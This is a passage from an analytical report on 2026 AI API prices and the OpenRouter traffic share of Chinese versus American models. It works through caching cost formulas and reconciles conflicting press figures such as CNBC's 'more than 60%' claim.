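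Published comparisons differ mostly because they compare different models. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) calls V4 Flash 20 to 50 times cheaper than comparable Anthropic models, which fits the price gap with Claude Sonnet. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026), from the consultancy Sinolytics, puts the gap at 89 times by comparing output prices with Claude Opus. It also quotes OpenRouter's data team as saying that Chinese open-weight models typically cost 60 to 90% less than the American flagships. That is a factor of 2.5 to 10, which fits Kimi K2.6 well.

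On 27 April, within days of releasing V4, DeepSeek announced a 75% discount on V4 Pro until 5 May and cut the price of cached input by 90% for all its models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026). V4 Flash's other prices stayed the same. DeepSeek must have extended the discount, because China Daily's *DeepSeek to maintain steep discounts* (Cheng, 2026) gives its planned end as the last Sunday in May. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the discount permanent on 22 May. Customers had already been paying the discounted price for almost four weeks, though many outlets treated the announcement as a new price cut.

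Xiaomi followed on 27 May with price cuts of up to 99%, according to its *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026). The 99% cut applies only to cached input in requests above 256,000 tokens, where the price in China fell from 2.80 yuan per million tokens to 0.025. For shorter requests, uncached input became 57% cheaper and output 71% cheaper. The Pro model's new dollar prices match those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the model's daily traffic on OpenRouter then rose by 111%.

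While some prices in China were falling, Zhipu AI had raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter, according to Caixin. American companies were also charging more for new models. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. EvoLink's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pricing Guide* lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, at $1.50 for input and $9 for output, three times the prices of Gemini 3 Flash. CometAPI, a reseller, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 needs about 40% fewer output tokens for agent tasks and puts the real increase at about 20%. That calculation applies only to output, but most tokens in agent tasks are input, and OpenAI had doubled that price too.

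### What cached input does to the bill

An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so the host can take most of the input from its cache, but only if the text matches the previous request from the first token. If an agent puts the current time at the top of its instructions, for instance, each request differs from the last one near the start, and the host has to process nearly everything again.

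OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge 10% of the normal input price for cached input. DeepSeek charges 2% for V4 Flash and 0.83% for V4 Pro. The cost of a job is then

$$\text{cost} = I\,\big[(1-h)\,p_{\text{in}} + h\,p_{\text{cache}}\big] + O\,p_{\text{out}},$$

where $I$ and $O$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, the three $p$ are the prices from the table, and $h$ is the share of input that comes from the cache.

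Suppose an agent uses 9.8 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens, the same 98-to-2 ratio as Hy3 preview's traffic. The agent in the earlier ten-step example would reach that much input after 97 steps. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, a million input tokens cost $0.0165 on average with V4 Flash:

$$0.1 \times 0.14 + 0.9 \times 0.0028 = 0.0165.$$

The input then costs 16 cents and the output 6 cents, for a total of 22 cents. With GPT-5.5, the average input price is $0.95, so the input costs $9.31 and the output $6, for a total of $15.31, or 70 times as much.

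The ratio depends heavily on $h$.

| Cost of the session with | h = 0 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.8 | h = 0.9 | h = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $1.43 | $0.76 | $0.35 | $0.22 | $0.11 |
| Hy3 preview | $0.70 | $0.52 | $0.41 | $0.37 | $0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.75 | $1.65 | $0.99 | $0.77 | $0.59 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $10.11 | $6.24 | $3.92 | $3.14 | $2.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | $55.00 | $32.95 | $19.72 | $15.31 | $11.78 |
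| GPT-5.5 relative to V4 Flash | 39 times | 44 times | 56 times | 70 times | 107 times |

Caching reduces DeepSeek customers' bills by a larger percentage than OpenAI customers' bills. Compared with no caching, caching 90% of the input reduces the GPT-5.5 bill by 72% and the V4 Flash bill by 85%. Longer sessions also allow more caching. At most 84% of the input could come from the cache in the ten-step task, while the limit over 97 steps is 98%. DeepSeek's price advantage therefore grew as agents took over more of OpenRouter's traffic, even if prices stayed the same.

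The formula changes slightly for Claude because Anthropic charges for storing text in the cache as well as for reusing it. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs 0.1 times that price. With Claude Opus 4.7 and 90% caching, the session costs $15.54, almost the same as with GPT-5.5. Anthropic also warns that the tokenizer it introduced with Opus 4.7 may turn the same text into up to 35% more tokens than its previous one did. At 35% more, the same work would cost about $21.

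The gap was much smaller for cheap American models. At 90% caching, the session costs $0.77 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $1.53 with Gemini 3 Flash and $2.30 with GPT-5.4 mini, all less than with Kimi K2.6. CAISI had rated GPT-5.4 mini close to V4 Pro and found V4 Pro only modestly cheaper to use. If CAISI used V4 Pro's launch price, that finding was soon out of date, because the session costs $0.63 with V4 Pro at the discounted price.

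### Why V4 Flash was cheaper than Hy3 preview

Hy3 preview had a lower list price than DeepSeek's V4 Flash but cost more per input token after accounting for caching. On 25 May, OpenRouter's effective price per million input tokens was $0.034 for Hy3 preview and $0.018 for V4 Flash.

The two effective prices imply nearly the same amount of caching, 86% of input for Hy3 preview and 89% for V4 Flash, so the difference comes from the price of cached input. SiliconFlow charged 44% of its normal input price, or $0.029, and DeepSeek charged a tenth of that price. Hy3 preview is cheaper when little of the input is cached, but V4 Flash becomes cheaper once more than about 74% comes from the cache. Before DeepSeek cut its price for cached input in late April, the session above would have cost $0.44 with V4 Flash, more than with Hy3 preview.

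Other companies that hosted V4 Flash charged 20 to 50% of their normal input price for cached input, so even among hosts of a single model, the one with lower headline prices could cost more to use. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists the model at $0.09 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $0.18 for output. The input and output prices are about a third below DeepSeek's, but the session would cost $0.30 at Doubleword and $0.22 at DeepSeek.

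Many customers probably didn't get the lowest price. OpenRouter's default rule at the time favoured hosts with low prices, and if it used list prices, a host charging $0.09 received about 2.4 times as many first attempts as DeepSeek. A conversation that moves to another host also loses its cache, because the new host hasn't processed the text before. Customers who wanted the $0.018 price had to select DeepSeek themselves and accept that their text would go to a Chinese company whose policy on OpenRouter allows training on their requests.

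### The cost of a whole set of tests

The press reported a much smaller gap in the same weeks. CNBC's Deirdre Bosa argued that cheap Chinese models threatened the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *CNBC's Deirdre Bosa argues cheap Chinese AI could derail OpenAI* (2026). She compared what Artificial Analysis had paid to run the same ten evaluations on each model. According to Digital Today, it paid $4,811 for Claude, $3,357 for ChatGPT, $1,071 for DeepSeek, $948 for Kimi and $544 for Zhipu's GLM. On these figures, ChatGPT cost about three times as much as DeepSeek.

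One reason is the choice of model. Vested Finance's *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* explains that the figures are for each company's most capable model, so "DeepSeek" means V4 Pro. The same tests cost $113 with V4 Flash, which led OpenRouter's ranking.

The $1,071 was also out of date, because Artificial Analysis must have used V4 Pro's launch price. With the discount that customers had been getting since 27 April, the run would have cost about $270. V4 Pro generated about 190 million output tokens in the tests. At the launch price these cost $661, which leaves $410, enough for about 240 million input tokens. At the discounted price the output would have cost only $165, and the remaining $906 would have bought over 2 billion input tokens, about six times as many as V4 Flash's bill allows for the same tests.

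| What is compared | GPT-5.5's cost relative to DeepSeek's |
|---|---|
| Test run, V4 Pro at its launch price (the published figures) | 3 times |
| Test run, V4 Pro at its discounted price | about 12 times |
| Test run, V4 Flash | 30 times |
| List price of new input, V4 Flash | 36 times |
| Agent session with 90% caching, V4 Flash | 70 times |
| List price of output, V4 Flash | 107 times |

The rest of the difference comes mostly from how many tokens the models generate. Even if the entire $3,357 for GPT-5.5 had gone on output, it could have generated at most 112 million tokens. V4 Flash generated 240 million, more than twice as many, for a lower score. Much of the cost of a test run, unlike that of an agent session, is for long answers to separate questions, so DeepSeek's very cheap cached input, where its price advantage is largest, makes little difference.

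The price per test run still doesn't reflect whether the answers are right. PitchBook (2026) proposes dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so its real cost is double. PitchBook adds that this formula understates the cost of cheap models, because a model that misinterprets a task will probably do so again. That objection is sound, but PitchBook's own example contradicts the formula. It claims that a model at a quarter of the price isn't cheaper if it needs three tries, but those three tries would cost only three quarters as much.

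Retries alone are unlikely to close a 70-fold price gap, because V4 Flash would have to fail about 69 times in 70 on tasks that GPT-5.5 always completes. The time people spend noticing and repairing failures is a more serious cost. V4 Flash saves about $15 in the session above, which equals fifteen minutes of repairs by a programmer who earns $60 an hour. Most of the saving remains when software can check the work automatically.

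### What made the Chinese models cheap

The best-supported explanation is that V4 Flash's design makes it cheap to run. The best evidence is what independent hosts charge for it. By June the cheapest one on OpenRouter charged $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, over a third less than DeepSeek itself. These hosts have no reason to lose money for DeepSeek's benefit, though some may be spending investors' money to win customers.

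V4 Pro's discounted price also looks less like dumping when compared with V4 Flash's. V4 Pro uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token as V4 Flash. Its input cost 12 times as much at launch and about three times as much after the discount. If DeepSeek covers its costs on V4 Flash, it probably comes close to covering them on V4 Pro. DeepSeek may have set the high launch price to limit demand while it was short of servers. It allowed each customer 2,500 simultaneous requests to V4 Flash but only 500 to V4 Pro.

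BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, traces this efficiency to American, Dutch and Japanese export controls. Chinese developers could not buy enough advanced chips, so they looked for designs that needed fewer. The argument is plausible, and V4's design fits it. But a shortage also makes chips more expensive, so export controls can explain low prices only if the gains in efficiency were larger than the extra cost of hardware.

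DeepSeek's price for cached input is harder to verify. Doubleword runs the same model and charges seven times as much for cached input, so the model's design can't fully explain DeepSeek's low price. DeepSeek may have a better storage system than other hosts, or it may be selling cached input below cost to attract agents. Xiaomi gives a technical reason for its similar price. It reports that it cut the cache data moved between types of memory to about a seventh and can now store nearly five times as many tokens. That might justify cutting the price of cached input to a fifth, but Xiaomi cut it to less than a fiftieth, probably more to match DeepSeek than because of the technical gains.

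Competition between hosts also lowered prices and pushed the cheapest offer for V4 Flash below its maker's price. OpenAI and Anthropic face no such competition because they don't publish their models' parameters. But competition can't explain why Hy3 preview had the lowest list price of all, since it had only one host.

Hy3 preview also seems the most likely model to have been subsidized. BestHub's *Tencent Hunyuan Launches Hy3 Preview* lists the prices on Tencent's own cloud service as 1.2 yuan (about $0.18) for input, 0.4 yuan ($0.06) for cached input and 4 yuan ($0.59) for output. SiliconFlow charged less than half as much for all three. GMICloud later became the model's only host on OpenRouter and charged $0.18, $0.06 and $0.60, almost exactly Tencent's prices. Either SiliconFlow could run the model for far less than Tencent could, or somebody accepted a loss, though no document shows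 who.

Sinolytics' Cheng argues that Chinese companies sell models at a loss to bring customers to their cloud platforms, and that state backing means they don't have to make a profit soon. Cheng gives no figures for either claim. The first claim fits Tencent and Alibaba, which have large cloud businesses, but not DeepSeek, which had the lowest effective prices and no cloud platform to promote.

The evidence for promotional spending is better. Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max at half price with free daily usage from 26 May. Xiaomi gave away 100 trillion tokens between 28 April and 26 May, about as many as OpenRouter processed in those four weeks. If customers' usage resembled the session above, these tokens were worth roughly $33 million at Xiaomi's old prices and $6 million at the new ones. American companies also give tokens away. Google, for example, let developers use Gemini 3 Flash and Flash-Lite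 for free within limits, in return for permission to use their text to improve its products.

Cheap electricity is the explanation for the price gap with the least evidence, and it would make little difference. A server with eight high-end GPUs draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which costs about $1 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while renting the server costs well over $10 an hour. Even free electricity would therefore lower the total cost by less than a tenth, whereas the prices differ by a factor of 36 or more.

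Thin margins are likely but poorly documented. BOFIT describes China's AI industry as weakly profitable because companies that publish their models count on earning money later from cloud and support services. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on large models, warned in April against blind price wars before companies had a sustainable business, a month before Xiaomi joined one. Caixin reports that Xiaomi's net profit fell by 43% in the first quarter, but this is weak evidence about its AI margins because Xiaomi mainly sells phones, cars and appliances. DeepSeek published no accounts. It was looking for investors in May, which gave it a reason to put growth before profit. It raised its prices in August.

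High American prices also account for part of the gap. OpenAI doubled the price of its flagship between two versions, and nothing suggests that its cost per token doubled too. Google sold Flash-Lite for an eighth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an American company could offer cheap tokens when it wanted to. OpenAI and Anthropic could charge $5 per million input tokens because many customers had work that cheaper models couldn't do well enough.

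## How the May share was counted, and why the figures disagree

CNBC reported that Chinese models had more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic in May 2026. That figure is almost certainly too high as a share of all tokens. The true share was probably between 38% and 51%, depending on how much of the traffic grouped under "Others" in OpenRouter's chart went to Chinese models. A share above 60% is consistent only with a count limited to the few models that the chart names.

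### Where "more than 60%" came from

Deirdre Bosa used the figure of more than 60% around 20 May in an article on the planned stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Today repeated it on 20 May and credited only "a report". A day later, Drecksler (2026), the editor of Shopifreaks, credited Bosa by name. The longest retelling is GMT8 Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic face valuation test on the eve of going public*. All three retellings describe a rise from about 1% in 2024 to more than 60% in May in nearly the same words, and cite only OpenRouter for the data. They don't say which week the figure covers, whether it includes all models, or who decided which models were Chinese.

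An article published around the 20th could cover at most the first 19 or 20 days of May. Bosa probably took a single week from the leaderboard. A summary of her video, CNBC's *How Cheap AI Could Derail OpenAI And Anthropic's IPOs* (2026), mentions that three of the five most-used models were Chinese, which also suggests she worked from the top of the ranking.

CNBC's later figures are the strongest evidence against the 60% figure. According to *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％* (一色, 2026), CNBC reported that Chinese models had 48% of OpenRouter's traffic in the last week of June and American models had 32%. A year earlier, the shares were 20% and 74%. Chinese models gained ground between May and June on the weekly chart, so their May share should have been lower than 48%.

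### Digital Applied's 45% and 59.6%

The marketing agency Digital Applied published another widely copied estimate, *Chinese AI Models Q2 2026*, on 12 April 2026. Its headline figures put the Chinese share at "45%+" and attribute it to six companies, but its own table gives those six a much larger share.

| Model maker | Weekly tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 4.21 | 21.1% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2.77 | 13.9% |
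| MiniMax | 1.62 | 8.1% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek | 1.11 | 5.6% |
| StepFun | 1.07 | 5.3% |
| Total | 11.90 | 59.6% |

The two figures may use different totals. Dividing each company's tokens by its share gives about 20 trillion for the whole service, but the National Business Daily counted 27 trillion for 30 March to 5 April. The six companies would have 44% of that larger total. The charted Chinese models had 12.96 trillion tokens that week, or 48%, which would also fit "45%+". Digital Applied doesn't explain how it calculated the headline figure.

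The table can't be fully right, because the report combines figures from different days. It lists 4.79 trillion tokens for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro but only 4.21 trillion for all of Xiaomi's models together. It also lists 1.64 trillion for Qwen3.6 Plus, which was the preview version's total. The finished model had 4.6 trillion in the week to 5 April, according to GMT8 Press.

A Chinese share near 60% is still possible for a few days around the start of April, when Alibaba and StepFun were offering popular models for free, though it would require about 28% of the tokens outside the chart that week to have been Chinese. The estimate can't be evidence for May. Both companies' free models had dropped off the chart by mid-April, and Digital Applied's report describes Tencent's presence on OpenRouter as minimal. Eleven days after the report's date, Tencent released the model that led the ranking in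 early May. A copy of the report saved on 30 May still had the April date.

### Old figures in later articles

Digital Applied's numbers were still circulating in the summer. In July, aicentral wrote in *The Undercut* that MiMo-V2-Pro had "recently" become the most-used model, with 21.1% of tokens compared with OpenAI's 7.5%. Those shares were from April, and the 21.1% covered all of Xiaomi's models. DeepSeek V4 Flash had led the ranking since May.

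In August, Fortune (2026) repeated the "more than 60%" figure, which may have been roughly right by then. It also put OpenRouter's traffic at over 20 trillion tokens a week, but that figure was outdated and matched the level of March and April. By early August, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 alone was processing 10.5 trillion tokens a week.

Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) gives the Chinese share as over 50% by mid-2026, which is plausible. It also lists implausible daily traffic figures for four Chinese companies: 3 trillion tokens for DeepSeek, 1.8 trillion for Tencent, about 0.76 trillion for Xiaomi and about 0.57 trillion for Z.ai. Those add up to almost 43 trillion a week, or 92% of the 46.7 trillion that OpenRouter processed in each of the last two full weeks of June. DeepSeek's actual total in mid-June was about 1.2 trillion a day.

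The 30 to 46% shares that CNBC reported cover only American companies that use OpenRouter. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* presents them as shares of the platform's traffic, so readers could easily think they contradict the 60%.

### One week in full: 27 April to 3 May

The National Business Daily, as reprinted by 經濟通, counted 23.9 trillion tokens across all of OpenRouter from 27 April to 3 May. It counted 7.942 trillion for the charted Chinese models and 3.258 trillion for the charted American ones.

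The two countries' charted models therefore processed 11.2 trillion tokens between them. The other 12.7 trillion, or 53% of all traffic, were in "Others". The Chinese share depends on what happens to those tokens:

$$\frac{7.942}{7.942 + 3.258} = 71\%, \qquad \frac{7.942}{23.9} = 33\%.$$

The 71% figure leaves "Others" out of the total, so it would match the Chinese share of all traffic only if Chinese models also had 71% of "Others". The 33% figure includes "Others" in the total but counts none of it as Chinese, so it would be correct only if Chinese models had no traffic in that category.

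Chinese models accounted for some of the 12.7 trillion tokens in "Others". DeepSeek V4 Pro processed about 0.41 trillion tokens that week, too few to appear on the chart, where the last-place model had 0.704 trillion. Adding V4 Pro alone raises the Chinese share from 33% to 35%. No model in "Others" can have had more than 0.704 trillion tokens, so the 12.7 trillion must have been spread over at least 19 models, and probably over hundreds.

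If $c$ is the Chinese part of "Others", the full Chinese share is

$$\frac{7.942 + 12.7\,c}{23.9}.$$

| Chinese part of "Others" | Chinese share of all traffic |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 71% | 71% |

CNBC's figure is right for this week only if Chinese models accounted for half of the tokens outside the chart, which are grouped as "Others". That is unlikely, because a larger share of American traffic than of Chinese traffic fell into that group.

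The newspaper specifies in its own articles that the country totals cover only charted models, but readers of the reprinted totals could easily miss this. Coinlive kept the qualification, while 經濟通 dropped it. Yang writes that in the week to 5 April, Chinese models accounted for 12.96 trillion of 27 trillion tokens and American models for 3.03 trillion, which leaves about 11 trillion unexplained.

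### The rest of May

The newspaper's articles and growth rates make it possible to fill in most of the month.

| Week (2026) | All traffic | Charted Chinese models | Charted US models | Charted Chinese share of all traffic | Chinese share without "Others" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April–3 May | 23.9 | 7.94 | 3.26 | 33% | 71% |
| 4–10 May | 25.7 | at least 6.7 | at least 3.2 | at least 26% | 68% |
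| 11–17 May | 26.9* | at least 4.8 | – | at least 18% | over 50% |
| 18–24 May | 28.9 | at least 6.5 | – | at least 22% | over 50% |
| 25–31 May | 31.8* | 11.1* | 4.2* | 35% | 72% |
| 1–7 June | 36.1 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 39% | 82% |
| 15–21 June | 46.7 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 40% | 77% |
| 22–28 June | 46.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 44% | 83% |

Traffic is in trillions of tokens. An asterisk marks a number derived from a growth rate, and a dash marks a missing total. The minimums include only the Chinese models with known totals (five for 4 to 10 May and two for each of the next two weeks), so the actual totals were higher. The 68% comes from a headline that put Chinese traffic at 2.11 times American traffic.

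The gaps are hard to narrow because the National Business Daily's articles disagree about whether charted Chinese traffic rose or fell in the week of 18 May. Its 8 June report calls 1 to 7 June the third straight week of growth. Two weeks later, 宋 counted 15 to 21 June as the fourth, although by the report's count it should have been the fifth.

Models entering or leaving the chart also distort the country totals. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro ranked eighth in the last week of May and then dropped off the chart, so any traffic it had in June was counted under "Others" instead of in the Chinese total. The distortion was larger for American models at the end of June. *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026) reports that their charted traffic fell by 26% in a week, from 5.76 to 4.25 trillion tokens. In the same week, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the chart for the first time in nearly four months. It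 had ranked ninth the week before, just behind a model with 1.69 trillion tokens, so its removal could account for the whole drop of 1.51 trillion even if its usage barely changed.

The chart for 11 to 17 May, the last full week before CNBC's article, included an anonymous model, Owl Alpha. The newspaper could not assign it to a country, so its tokens probably counted towards neither total. Including them in the denominator would lower the Chinese share of that week's charted traffic.

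That is one of several ways to arrive at a number just above 60%. Another is to count every model not made by the three largest American companies as Chinese. 宋 cites the research firm Exponential View, which found that the combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% in June 2025 to 33% in June 2026. The remaining 67% includes models from xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and unidentified makers as well as Chinese ones. Bosa could also have used the 61% figure from February, which was a share of the ten most-used models. A share of the top models in mid-May seems the most likely source, but without a stated method this is a guess.

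### Was an American model or company still in the top three?

Another measure of the shift is whether any American "provider" remained in the top three. "Provider" can mean a model or the company that made it, and the two rankings differ.

An American model was in third place for much of May. Only the first two models were Chinese in the week to 3 May, according to 經濟通. Tencent's chart for 23 April to 12 May has Claude Sonnet 4.6 third, with 4.0 trillion tokens. On 25 May the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) ran the headline "China takes the top two places in the global AI model ranking" (translated), which is listed under related articles in the newspaper's later article *中国产品包揽全球大模型调用量前五 国产大模型调用量全球领先* (2026). Max Woolf's *The mysterious Hy3 LLM is topping OpenRouter Model Rankings* (2026) also has Claude in third place on 25 May.

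Chinese models took all of the top three places in the week of 1 to 7 June, when the new MiniMax M3 entered in third place with 2.5 trillion tokens. They had also held all three places in late March and early April, but not in May. The National Business Daily reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both fell out of the top five in the June week, Sonnet for the first time in nearly two months.

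The ranking of companies is less complete, but Anthropic was very probably in the top three in early May. Claude Sonnet processed 4.0 trillion tokens over 20 days, or about 1.4 trillion a week, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 1.17 trillion on the leaderboard of about 28 April. The two add up to nearly 2.6 trillion a week, not counting Anthropic's other models. Tencent was first, which gmt8press confirms for the week when Hy3 preview processed 3.66 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had 2.37 trillion, slightly less than the two Claude models combined.

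DeepSeek took over first place on 11 May. The National Business Daily's report on the first week of June ranks DeepSeek ahead of Anthropic and Google, and MiniMax ahead of Xiaomi and Tencent. The newspaper would probably have mentioned it if MiniMax had also passed Anthropic and Google, so the likely order was DeepSeek, then the two American companies, then the three other Chinese ones.

An American company may have led in May as a whole. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), from the French business site Journal du Net (JDN), ranks model makers by month and puts DeepSeek first only from June. Tencent's weekly totals for May add up to less than DeepSeek's, so if JDN is right, neither company led in May. Google is the obvious candidate because it was among the top five in all twelve months of JDN's analysis and first in four of them, more than any other company.

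### When Chinese models took the lead

OpenRouter and JDN compared the two countries using OpenRouter's own data, but their dates for the Chinese lead are about eleven weeks apart.

OpenRouter analysed its request logs and wrote that Chinese models had passed American ones in token share "as of early June". In 2025, American models processed about three-quarters of all tokens. Models from other countries had a tiny share in 2026, so Chinese models would have needed nearly half of all traffic to pass American ones.

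JDN used OpenRouter's public daily data and found that Chinese models led almost every day from about 19 March. That disagrees with OpenRouter and seems to conflict with the National Business Daily, which reported American models ahead for two weeks in April. The conflict with the newspaper is easier to resolve, because its totals leave out "Others", so Chinese models may have kept the overall lead in April.

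Private traffic probably doesn't explain the gap between JDN and OpenRouter. The public data leaves it out and the logs might include it, but the two seem to cover almost the same traffic. OpenRouter's analysis covers "over 450 trillion" tokens from 1 January to 14 June. The newspaper's weekly totals from 16 March to 14 June, including an estimate for one missing week, add up to about 354 trillion. That leaves about 96 trillion for January to mid-March, or about 9 trillion a week, which fits the growth in weekly traffic from under 6 trillion in late November to 12 trillion in late February.

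A better explanation is that JDN probably had data on fewer models, because OpenRouter's public dataset names only each day's top 50. Bug's *SAD i kineske tvrtke obučavaju gotovo sve najkorištenije AI modele na svijetu* (2026) reports a similar analysis of the daily top 50, in which the number of Chinese models rose from five in early 2025 to 20 in May 2026. American companies still had the most models in the top 50.

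Leaving out less-used models can change which country is ahead. Suppose American models have 42% of all tokens, Chinese models 40% and others 18%. Suppose also that models outside the top 50 have 15% of all tokens, with 12 points going to American models and one to Chinese models. Counting only the top 50 would then put Chinese models ahead by 39 points to 30. The real split outside the top 50 is unknown, but American companies do have more old and specialised models on OpenRouter.

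A change of name may also have affected JDN's date for the start of the lasting Chinese lead, which is one day after Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was its MiMo-V2-Pro. Hunter Alpha had processed 0.67 trillion tokens in its first five days, or about 0.13 trillion a day, nearly 5% of OpenRouter's traffic at the time. If JDN classified Hunter Alpha as anonymous and MiMo-V2-Pro as Chinese, the Chinese share would have jumped by several percentage points overnight without anyone changing models.

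OpenRouter's "early June" may also refer to a different lead from JDN's, in which case both dates could be right. The sentence accompanies a chart that compares 2025 with 2026, so it could refer to all tokens since January rather than a single week. American models had a large lead at the start of the year, and Chinese models would have needed months in front to catch up on the total. For example, if American models had led by 25 points on the first 100 trillion tokens, they would have been 25 trillion tokens ahead. A Chinese lead averaging eight points on the 310 trillion tokens from 16 March to 7 June would have cancelled that out almost exactly.

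### How much of the lead was free

JDN also calculated that free Chinese models accounted for about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic and concluded that free access does not explain the rise. That conclusion is reasonable for the whole period, but the 10% is an average, and the share varied widely from week to week. Total traffic grew almost 18-fold over JDN's eleven months, from 21 trillion tokens a month to more than 380 trillion, so the average mostly reflects the summer.

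In the week to 5 April, Alibaba's and StepFun's free models alone had about 28% of all traffic. In the week to 3 May, the free version of Tencent's Hy3 preview had 12.7%, but without it the charted Chinese models would still have led the American ones by 4.9 trillion tokens to 3.3 trillion. After Tencent's free period ended on 8 May, both leading Chinese models were paid. Free access increased the Chinese lead in early May but was not the only reason for it, and it can explain little of the lead at the end of the month.

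### Majority or plurality?

A share of all traffic in May requires an estimate of how much of "Others" was Chinese. Two other figures allow a rough one.

The lower estimate is based on data from late June. If CNBC's 48% applies to the week of 22 to 28 June, Chinese models processed about 22.4 trillion of that week's 46.7 trillion tokens. The charted Chinese models processed 20.4 trillion, so the rest would have processed about 2 trillion of the 22.1 trillion tokens in "Others", or 9%. The same calculation would give American models about 48% of "Others". Applying these percentages to "Others" in the earlier weeks gives the following shares of all traffic.

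| Week (2026) | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April–3 May | 38% | 39% |
| 25–31 May | 40% | 38% |
| 1–7 June | 44% | 34% |

This estimate shows the two countries about level throughout May and Chinese models moving clearly ahead in the first week of June. OpenRouter dates the change to the same week, if its statement refers to weekly traffic.

CNBC's figures leave 20% of the traffic in late June unassigned, which doesn't fit OpenRouter's observation that models from countries other than the US and China had almost none. CNBC's American shares, 32% in June and 74% a year earlier, are very close to Exponential View's 33% and 72% for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone, so CNBC may have left out smaller American companies such as xAI and Nvidia. The unassigned tokens might also belong to stealth models or to models outside the top 50, some of them Chinese. Excluding the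 unassigned tokens would raise the Chinese share from 48% to 60%, which may partly explain why JDN puts it at nearly two-thirds in July.

The higher estimate is based on a week in mid-April, when open-weight models had 48.4% of all tokens. It assumes that four-fifths of those tokens went to Chinese models, which would give them about 31% of "Others" that week. If their share of "Others" was the same in May, Chinese models had 50% of all traffic in the week to 3 May and 51% in the last week of the month, well ahead of American models.

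Chinese models therefore probably had a larger share of May traffic than any other country's models, though the lower estimate gives a tie. They could have had a narrow majority in some weeks, but only at the top of the range. A share above 60% would have required them to have about half of "Others" in both the first and last weeks of the month, far more than either estimate suggests.

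## What the May figures say about AI use beyond OpenRouter

OpenRouter handled at most about 1.5% of the tokens that AI models processed worldwide in May 2026, so a Chinese lead there covered only a small part of the world's AI use. Chinese models' share of spending on OpenRouter was also much smaller than their share of tokens, probably between a tenth and a fifth.

### How OpenRouter compares with the big companies

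OpenRouter's weekly totals add up to about 124 trillion tokens for May, or 4.0 trillion a day. Larger companies publish their volumes per minute, month or year, so the table converts all figures to tokens per day. For example, *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reported that Google's APIs were processing 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27.4 trillion a day.

| Volume | Date | Trillion tokens a day | OpenRouter's May traffic as a share of it |
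|---|---|---|---|
| China, all uses | March 2026 | 140 | 3% |
| China, all uses | June 2026 | over 500 | under 1% |
| ByteDance's Doubao | April 2026 | over 120 | 3% |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 103 | 4% |
| Google, APIs only | May 2026 | 27.4 | 15% |
| OpenAI, APIs only | 31 March 2026 | 21.6 | 18% |
| Microsoft Foundry | year to June 2025 | 1.4 | too old to compare |

The API totals of Google and OpenAI are the fairest comparison with OpenRouter's, because they also count requests from developers' software. Google's figure for all products includes the AI summaries in its search engine, which reach 2.5 billion people a month whether or not they want to use an AI model. The API totals overlap slightly with OpenRouter's. For example, a Gemini request made through OpenRouter also passes through Google's API, so both companies count it.

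OpenAI said its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, in a statement that The Stack dates to 31 March. OpenRouter's volume that week was 18% of OpenAI's. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues had put OpenRouter at 1 trillion tokens a day and OpenAI's API at 8.6 trillion, a ratio of about 12%. OpenRouter was therefore growing faster than OpenAI's API, though from a much smaller base.

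Microsoft's figure is harder to use. Yang writes that Microsoft processed over 500 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025. But Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave that number for "this year", which most likely means the financial year that ended in June 2025. If so, the daily rate was 1.4 trillion, half of what Yang's dates imply. On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said only that over 300 customers were on track to process more than a trillion tokens each that year on Foundry, its service for building AI applications. That puts the total above 0.8 trillion a day, and it could be many times higher.

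The Chinese figure of 140 trillion tokens comes from Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration. Zhu, in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*, reports it as average daily use in China, while BOFIT describes it as the use of Chinese models. The two definitions cover mostly the same tokens, since the leading American companies don't offer their models in mainland China. But tokens that a DeepSeek model processes on an American server would count only under BOFIT's definition. Zhu's definition is closer to what Liu announced.

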